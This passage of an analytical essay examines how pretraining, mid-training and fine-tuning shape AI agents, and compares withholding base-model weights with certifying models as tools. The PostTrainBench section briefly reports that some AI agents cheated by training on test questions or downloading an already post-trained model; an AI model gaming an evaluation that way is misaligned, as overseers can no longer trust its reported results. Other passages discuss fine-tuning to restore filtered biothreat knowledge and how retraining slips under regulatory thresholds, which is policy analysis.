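An agent also can't rely on search to reveal what it has failed to consider. When repairing a program, for example, it may not look up a security rule if it doesn't know that such a rule exists. Background knowledge from pretraining helps an agent notice what it is missing, recognise a reliable answer and connect that answer with the rest of the task. Some of this knowledge would be hard to replace however many searches the agent ran.

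Skills are harder to look up than facts. In the HumanEval test of the 1930-style models, the prompt supplied working Python functions, much as a search tool might. The models could copy and adapt these examples, but they could not write longer programs of their own. A stronger base model can learn more from a few examples, so more pretraining would probably raise this limit.

For a specialised agent, developers can put the knowledge it needs into the weights so that the agent doesn't have to look it up each time. *SWE-Spot* (2026) describes agents with 4 billion weights, trained intensively on particular code projects. On several software tasks, they outperformed open models up to eight times as large, including Qwen3-Coder-30B, and needed less computation to run. But this works only when the developer knows in advance which projects the agent will work on. The training adds knowledge of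 a few codebases to a model that can already program, which is a much smaller job than teaching talkie to program.

### Facts filtered out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether later training can restore missing knowledge. The researchers wanted to know whether never teaching an open model certain facts could make it safer. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data, then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

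The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, often fail within a few dozen updates. Filtering held up at least ten times longer than the existing methods it was compared with.

But filtering did little to stop the models from using the same information when it appeared in the prompt. The filtered models lacked certain facts but could still read and reason, so a search tool that found the right text could supply those facts. For isolated facts, providing text while the agent works can therefore succeed where fairly long fine-tuning has trouble.

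This seems to conflict with the large gains from agentic training, some of which took only a few hundred examples. The difference is probably that an agent uses the same tool format and working habits in almost every task, so each example helps with many others. But when a model learns one fact about a specialised field, that usually doesn't help it learn another, so it needs text that covers each of them.

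The result is limited because it comes from only 300 million tokens of training. The mid-training run described below is a thousand times as long, and a run of that length might restore much of what filtering removed. But developers may have trouble finding that much useful text on a rare and sensitive subject. They can generate records of agents at work in almost any quantity, so a shortage of agent data in pretraining is much easier to correct later.

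### Mid-training a model after its release

Su and colleagues took Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a published base model, and mid-trained it on about 300 billion tokens to prepare it for work as a search agent. They call the resulting agent AgentFounder. Recording that many tokens of real searches would have been very expensive, so the team mostly generated training text without running any new tool calls:

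1. Language models broke web pages, encyclopaedia articles and old search results into short facts and grouped them by the people, places or things they concerned.
2. A model combined several facts from one group into a difficult question. One example used three facts about Paris, and answering it meant going from a museum's visitor numbers to the right air show, then to an airline's aircraft order.
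3. A model wrote a plan for answering the question and the first tool call, but no software carried out the call.
4. Another model judged whether the plan was likely to find the necessary facts, and the team discarded plans that failed.

The team also reused complete trajectories, including failed ones that earlier training runs had discarded. For each step, a model wrote several alternative actions. The training text listed these with the original action, marked which one the agent had chosen, and included the real result. It ended with whether the attempt had succeeded. This was meant to teach the model being trained to compare possible actions instead of only imitating one sequence.

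The first 200 billion tokens used passages of up to 32,000 tokens, and the last 100 billion used passages of up to 128,000. Together, these were less than 1% of the tokens Alibaba had used to pretrain the model. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned both the original base model and the mid-trained one on three sets of examples. Each pair of scores in the table lists the original base model's score first and the mid-trained model's second.

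| Fine-tuning examples | BrowseComp | BrowseComp in Chinese | GAIA (text only) | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 26.9% → 31.4% | 29.8% → 35.6% | 67.0% → 72.8% | 23.5% → 30.4% |
| Set B | 28.6% → 39.9% | 35.6% → 43.3% | 71.8% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 31.5% |
| Set C | 24.5% → 38.8% | 36.7% → 44.3% | 68.9% → 71.8% | 27.9% → 28.9% |

The mid-trained model scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by an average of about 6 points. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky choice of fine-tuning data. But some of the gains are tiny. The text-only part of GAIA has 103 questions, so the 1-point gain with set B corresponds to a single question.

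On average, this mid-training raised scores by 10.0 points on BrowseComp and 4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, which supports Su and colleagues' argument that it helps searching more than answering knowledge-heavy questions. With set A, however, Humanity's Last Exam scores improved more. The pattern probably depends on what the fine-tuning examples already teach.

Fine-tuning made a larger difference than mid-training. The released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba had post-trained for general use, scored 0.5% on BrowseComp with tools. Agents fine-tuned for search from the plain base model scored between 24.5% and 28.6%, and mid-training added another 4.5 to 14.3 points. The agent fine-tuned on set B without mid-training beat every open-source rival in the comparison except DeepSeek-V3.1. This weakens the paper's claim that the lack of a suitable base model is "the root cause" of poor open-source agents.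 Many of those agents apparently also needed better fine-tuning examples.

Mid-training and fine-tuning did reinforce each other, though. On BrowseComp, the choice among the three sets of fine-tuning examples changed the score by 4.1 points for the original base model and 8.5 points for the mid-trained one. Set C gave the lowest score on the original model and almost the highest on the mid-trained one. A developer who tested the sets only on the original model would probably have rejected Set C.

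A developer may be able to get much of the benefit with a sixth of the 300 billion tokens. In experiments with set A, mid-training on 50 billion tokens produced BrowseComp scores of 31.4% to 35.5%, depending on training details, while the full run scored 31.4% with the same fine-tuning set. This result may not apply to other benchmarks or fine-tuning sets, because Su and colleagues report that average performance rises steadily with more data.

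The comparison has two weaknesses. The original base model received no extra training in place of mid-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether 300 billion tokens of ordinary text, or much longer SFT, would have helped as much. Other language models wrote much of the data, so part of the gain may be distillation from their pretraining, as it was for mini-coder and SWE-TRACE.

NVIDIA's mid-training recipe for Nemotron 3.5 Super is similar in scale, but its data is mostly code projects and bug fixes, with only a small share of trajectories. AgentFounder's data is much closer to what the finished agent does. Preparing a model for agentic work can therefore mean teaching it more about the subject, more about how to act, or both.

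### Do the gains survive reinforcement learning?

AgentFounder received SFT but no RL, so its gains might shrink with further training. RL teaches some of the same habits as agent data in mid-training, such as using tools correctly and persisting after a failed search. If the agent trained from the original base model has more of these habits left to learn, RL could help it catch up. In SWE-TRACE, RL added little after distillation, which suggests a similar overlap.

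But RL could also preserve the lead or increase it. In the 50-billion-token experiments, mid-training on the invented questions and plans raised BrowseComp pass@1 from 26.9% to 31.4% and pass@3 from 38.0% to 49.9%. The mid-trained agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on many more questions, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. On GAIA, pass@1 and pass@3 rose by about the same amount, so mid-training doesn't always raise pass@3 so much more than pass@1.

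The clearest controlled evidence comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's arithmetic experiments, in which mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone at the same total compute. The benefit of mid-training remained after RL, even though the mid-trained model received less RL. This makes it plausible that AgentFounder's gains would also persist, but because the experiments used small models without tools, they don't show how much of those gains would remain.

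A good test would give both of Su and colleagues' base models the same SFT and then the same RL until their scores levelled off. Mid-training would mainly save time if the gap closed, but would have raised the practical limit for that method if the gap remained.

### Where the base model ends

Mid-training makes it hard to say what counts as the base model. AgentFounder's mid-training and the talkie agents' fine-tuning both trained a model to predict the next token in text about agents at work. The fine-tuning used perhaps 1.4 billion tokens and computed the loss only on those the agent had written. The mid-training used about 200 times as much text and came before the model had learned to follow instructions. The two differ in amount and method, and a developer could choose almost any point between them.

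Post-training one generation of agents can also produce training data for the next generation's base model. For example, AgentFounder's mid-training data included rejected trajectories from earlier post-training.

The three claims about a cap therefore need a stated starting point for training. For the practical limit, this means stating whether the budget includes mid-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with set C reaches 24.5% on BrowseComp without mid-training, while the same published weights reach 38.8% with it. Neither score is necessarily the limit, but a developer who ignored mid-training would underestimate what those weights can reach by at least 14 percentage points.

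The ranking effect still appears if the two versions count as separate base models, because the mid-trained version produced the better agent with every set of examples. But the versions are the same size and share almost all of their pretraining, so a ranking based on size or original pretraining compute would not show the difference.

The label "base model" is less useful than a description of the starting weights, the number of tokens in each later stage and the source of the data. AgentFounder's mid-training used more tokens than talkie's entire pretraining. Training talkie on another 300 billion tokens of modern text and code might make it a much better software agent, but most of its knowledge of software would then come from that later training.

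## Would withholding strong base models limit agents more than certifying released models as tools?

Withholding strong base models would do more than certification to limit the agents that outsiders can train, unless the weights of equally strong models are already public. They often are at present, so withholding could limit future agents much more than today's. Certification would do more to limit agents that companies run on their own servers, because a developer that withholds a model's weights can still build an agent from them and sell access to it.

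### What each proposal would check

Two proposals from 2025 include the idea of allowing tools while holding back agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system designed to be non-agentic. To keep it that way, they would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, or restrict it to questions about hypothetical situations. One intended use is to help researchers build more powerful AI safely without relying on agents.

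*Keep The Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, opposes building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee they are secure, and recommends "Tool AI" instead. Aguirre also wants governments to track computing power, cap it by law and hold developers of highly autonomous systems strictly liable, so his proposal doesn't rely on certification.

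A certifier could examine how a developer trained a model, as the Scientist AI proposal suggests, or give the model tasks and see whether it acts on its own. Neither check covers what someone else could later train the model to do. Developers already train ordinary base models to predict text, which involves no interaction with the world, and then turn them into agents. Scientist AI would have further safeguards, but anyone with its weights could try to train it into an agent too.

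The most detailed text on limiting strong models is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.

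The limit on training compute that Scher and colleagues propose goes further than withholding, because it would stop developers from making the strongest models at all. They would rather set limits by capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already explain when someone who modifies a model, such as by training it further, takes on the legal duties of its provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

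The new provider's duties usually cover only the modification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, but they are much broader for models with systemic risk. The threshold applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original developer, however extensive, counts as part of the same model's life. The rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights.

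| Policy | What officials would check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tool certification | How the model behaves, or how its developer trained it | Before release |
| Withholding | How strong an agent others could train from the weights | Before publication of the weights |
| Draft treaty | Compute, code, data and training methods | Before and during training |
| EU rule on modification | Compute used for the modification | When an outsider modifies a model |

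### The same decision for a 4B and a 30B model

Suppose a regulator had to decide whether Alibaba could publish Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and tested them as agents before any agentic training. The 4B model and the base version of the 30B model both solved less than 8% of SWE-bench Verified at that stage, so the regulator might approve both as tools.

Han and colleagues then trained both models with SWE-TRACE, their combination of distillation and RL. The table shows the best agent that outsiders could train with this method under each decision. In the last column, outsiders can also have a second model help the agent choose its actions.

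| Decision | Weights available for retraining | Best score | Best score with guided actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify both as tools | 4B and 30B | 63.5% | 71.2% |
| Withhold the 30B model | 4B | 38.9% | 40.7% |
| Reduction from withholding | | 24.6 points | 30.5 points |

If anyone may retrain both models, certifying them does not lower the score an agent can reach. The certificate describes the weights as released, but the agent's eventual score depends on how good the base model was and what people do with the weights afterward. A legal ban on retraining would limit people who obey it, but it would be hard to enforce against someone working in private.

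The argument works even if the 4B model has no hard limit, as long as the ranking effect holds and outsiders can't easily raise the model's practical limit. If someone found an affordable way to get 63.5% from the 4B model, withholding the 30B model would have gained only the time it took to find it.

A 24.6-point reduction in the score may overstate how much less a determined user can do. If an automatic check can recognise success, the user could run the weaker agent many times and complete many of the tasks it usually fails.

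Withholding a model's weights also doesn't stop others from training on its outputs. Claude's weights are not public, but it wrote some of the examples that SWE-TRACE used for training. A company that sells access to a strong model can try to detect customers who collect its outputs for training, but some distillation would probably continue.

### Compute is a poor way to tell the two models apart

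A regulator would need a way to decide which models are strong enough to withhold. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it in advance. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of weights used per token times the number of training tokens. With Alibaba's figure of 36 trillion tokens, this gives about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP for Qwen3-4B and 7.1 × 10²³ for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only 3.3 billion of its weights for each token.

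The weaker model therefore took slightly more compute to pretrain. A cap low enough to block the 30B model would also have blocked the 4B model, while the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked neither. (Both would have needed approval from inspectors.)

Tests of the base model would make a better criterion. Yu and colleagues' tests only rank models, but a regulator could use them to judge whether a new model would be a better starting point for training agents than any model already published.

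### Agentic training is too small for the existing thresholds

A government could instead let developers publish weights, then control what others do with them. Scher and colleagues favour this for models already public. They accept that nobody can stop people from using such models, but think governments can stop large modifications.

However, turning a published model into an agent doesn't take a large modification by their standard. Together AI's RL run on Qwen3-32B took six days on 64 GPUs. If these were NVIDIA H100 AI chips, the run used at most about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is a third of the treaty's limit for further training, though the run might still need approval. It is also about half a percent of the compute used to pretrain the model, far below the EU's threshold of one third.

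By the same rule of thumb, mid-training AgentFounder, Alibaba's search agent, on 300 billion tokens took roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is below the level at which the treaty would require approval, but the rule leaves out some of the extra computation for long passages, which could push the total above that level. Everything after pretraining in Olmo 3's final runs took only about 14% of the compute, so someone who repeated all those stages on a published base model would be well short of a third.

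The treaty would also leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Together AI's run would take about 24 days on such a cluster if the work could be divided efficiently. The run might be illegal without approval, but inspectors would have no routine way to detect it.

Lowering the thresholds would require regulators to review many ordinary research projects. Neither threshold was designed to catch this kind of training. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, and the EU rule mainly determines who has to provide documentation and manage risk.

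### Many strong base models are already public

Regulators can no longer withhold either the 4B or the 30B model compared here, because Alibaba published both in 2025. Stronger base models have followed. The ten that Yu and colleagues tested include DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, Tencent's Hy3-Preview-Base and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base, as well as American models from NVIDIA and Google.

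DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified after its developer's post-training, 17 points more than the 30B agent from SWE-TRACE. Withholding one more model as strong as the 30B model would therefore not lower the best reachable score, and neither would certification. Withholding it might still matter to people who can't afford to train or run a model as large as DeepSeek's.

If only American companies withheld their base models, there would be little effect on the best public model from which to train an agent. The agent trained from Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest American base model in the study, solves 70.7% of the tasks, almost 10 percentage points less than the agent trained from DeepSeek's model. An effective policy would need the cooperation of the Chinese developers that publish the strongest open models, and they would be giving up one of their main ways of competing with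 American companies.

A country could still preserve the lead that closed models, whose weights are private, have over open-weight ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

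A lag measured in months depends on how quickly the leading models improve. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also varies by field, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists it as six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026.

Some evidence suggests that the overall lag is larger than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI found something similar on PortBench, its private software test. Part of the difference may arise because outside companies run the open models for private tests, and a poor setup can lower a model's score.

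According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, open models are likely to stay close behind closed ones in coding because public code and automatic checks give developers so much to train on.

If every developer stopped publishing strong weights today, closed models would pull further ahead each month. The public base models would stay the same, but agents trained from them would probably keep improving for some time, as DeepSeek's did between R1 and R1-0528. If even one capable developer continued to publish, the public would be only as far behind as that developer's best published model.

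### Keeping back only the raw checkpoint

Some developers publish a post-trained model without the base model it came from. This withholds very little, because people can train the post-trained weights further. Nebius, Together AI and Olmedo all got their large gains from models that were already trained to follow instructions. OpenAI released gpt-oss only in post-trained form, and OpenAI's own researchers could still train it further.

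Withholding would have to cover both the raw and post-trained versions of a model to have much effect. For someone who mainly wants a working agent, the post-trained version is often the better starting point because it already follows instructions and may be able to call tools. A raw checkpoint gives developers more freedom because they can mid-train it without first overcoming behaviors from someone else's post-training. Researchers also need it to study what pretraining contributes.

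### Smaller models keep improving

A fixed definition of a strong model would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years and less than 4 × 10²² in three. This is one reason their treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

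The necessary hardware is also getting smaller. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

A regulator could respond by using capability tests to decide which models count as strong. A later 4B model would then qualify if it yielded an agent as good as one trained from today's 30B model. But the policy would keep extending to smaller and cheaper models, which more groups can train from scratch, so it would become harder to enforce each year.

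Limits on large models could even speed this up. Aguirre expects that under compute caps, companies would put more effort into improving smaller systems, which he sees as an advantage because it would leave plenty of room for a profitable industry of specialised tools. But better small models would also be better starting points for agents, so withholding strong base models is more realistic as a way to gain time than as a permanent limit.

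### AI systems are learning to do the post-training

Certification offers more protection when retraining a model takes rare skills. *PostTrainBench* tests whether AI agents can retrain models. According to Epoch AI, an agent receives a base model with 1 to 4 billion weights, one H100 GPU and ten hours. It must improve the model without human help, including choosing the data and writing the training code. The score averages results from four base models and seven tests.

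In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* (2026) reported a score of 23.2% for the best agent, against 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the four base models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results for one of those models, Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Who did the post-training | Average of seven tests | Tool calls (BFCL) | Open-ended chat (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
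| Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 37.2% |
| Agent using Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Alibaba | 44.8% | 84.0% | 49.2% |

The agent using GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained model and Alibaba's version. The model it trained did better than Alibaba's on tool calls, the skill in the table that matters most for making another agent. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, was nearly level with Opus 4.8 on average, but the model it trained failed every tool-calling question.

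These results don't mean that an AI system can already reproduce SWE-TRACE. The base models are small, and BFCL tests whether a model calls functions correctly, which is much easier than repairing software over dozens of steps. The agents could also train their models for a particular test, while Alibaba had to make a model useful for many purposes. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained.

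Progress may still be quick. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many practice tasks for teaching models this skill. It also lists several recent systems that improved results on PostTrainBench by giving agents a more structured way to work, such as by organising their search for training data.

Automation lets people retrain models who couldn't do it themselves, which weakens any certificate issued without considering retraining. Retraining also takes very little compute. Ten hours on one H100 is at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 300 times below the level at which the draft treaty would require approval.

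### What withholding would cost

Most controlled experiments on how base models affect agents depend on open weights, because outsiders can't retrain a closed model from an earlier checkpoint or look for changes in its weights. If developers withheld every strong model, independent researchers would have to study weaker ones and hope the results carried over, or work under terms set by the companies they were examining.

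Open models also keep prices down. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. According to Interconnects, costs fall greatly once an open model can handle a task. Without new open models, many customers would depend on a few companies for the most capable systems, and those companies would have less reason to lower their prices.

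These benefits come with demonstrated risks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Security teams can use the same model to find and test weaknesses in their own software. Whether its release helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can distribute fixes.

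A developer that withholds a model unnecessarily can publish it later, but one that publishes a dangerous model can't get the weights back. This favours caution with a model that is clearly a better starting point for training agents than any public one. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a model that is no better than several already available.

### What certification can do

Most organisations would obey a law that required certified systems. A bank or hospital buying an AI tool would have a strong reason to choose an approved one, and a cloud company would risk its business by offering an unapproved one. Certification could also cover products built on foreign base models, which a country can't control by withholding its own.

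Certification suits hosted services particularly well. Customers send requests to the provider's computers and never receive the weights, so they can't retrain the model unless the provider offers that as a service. The provider can also suspend an account or withdraw the model if the model turns out to be more autonomous than the certifier thought.

Customers can make even a hosted model part of an agent by connecting it to tools with their own harness. The harness can greatly change the model's score, so a certifier would have to test the model with a good harness as well as in the developer's chat window.

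Before a model's weights are published, certification could include a retraining test. The certifier would spend a stated budget on turning the model into an agent and approve publication only if the agent's capabilities stayed below an agreed level. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it tried to find the worst-case capabilities of gpt-oss. Agents that automate post-training could make such tests cheaper, and the certifier could run several attempts with different methods.

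A weak test could badly mislead a regulator. Anyone relying on Qin and colleagues' light fine-tuning of the 30B base model would have estimated a score 44 points below the one SWE-TRACE reached. The certifier would need a large budget and a generous margin for better methods, and should probably compare the base model with others whose agents have already been trained extensively.

### Using both policies

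A retraining test would remove much of the difference between certification and withholding, because if a model failed, its developer would have to keep the weights private. Models that passed could still be published, so researchers and smaller companies would keep most of the benefits of openness.

If a model failed, its developer could still offer it through a hosted service, subject to certification as a tool. If a government wanted to allow some agents as well, it could license them separately and require closer monitoring. In either case, the government could regulate what the service does, and the public would not get the means to retrain the model.

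If a government acted alone, certifying hosted and commercial systems would have a more immediate effect than withholding base models, because certification would apply to everyone selling in that country. Withholding would add most when a developer was about to publish a base model clearly stronger than any already available and other leading developers had agreed to the same rule.
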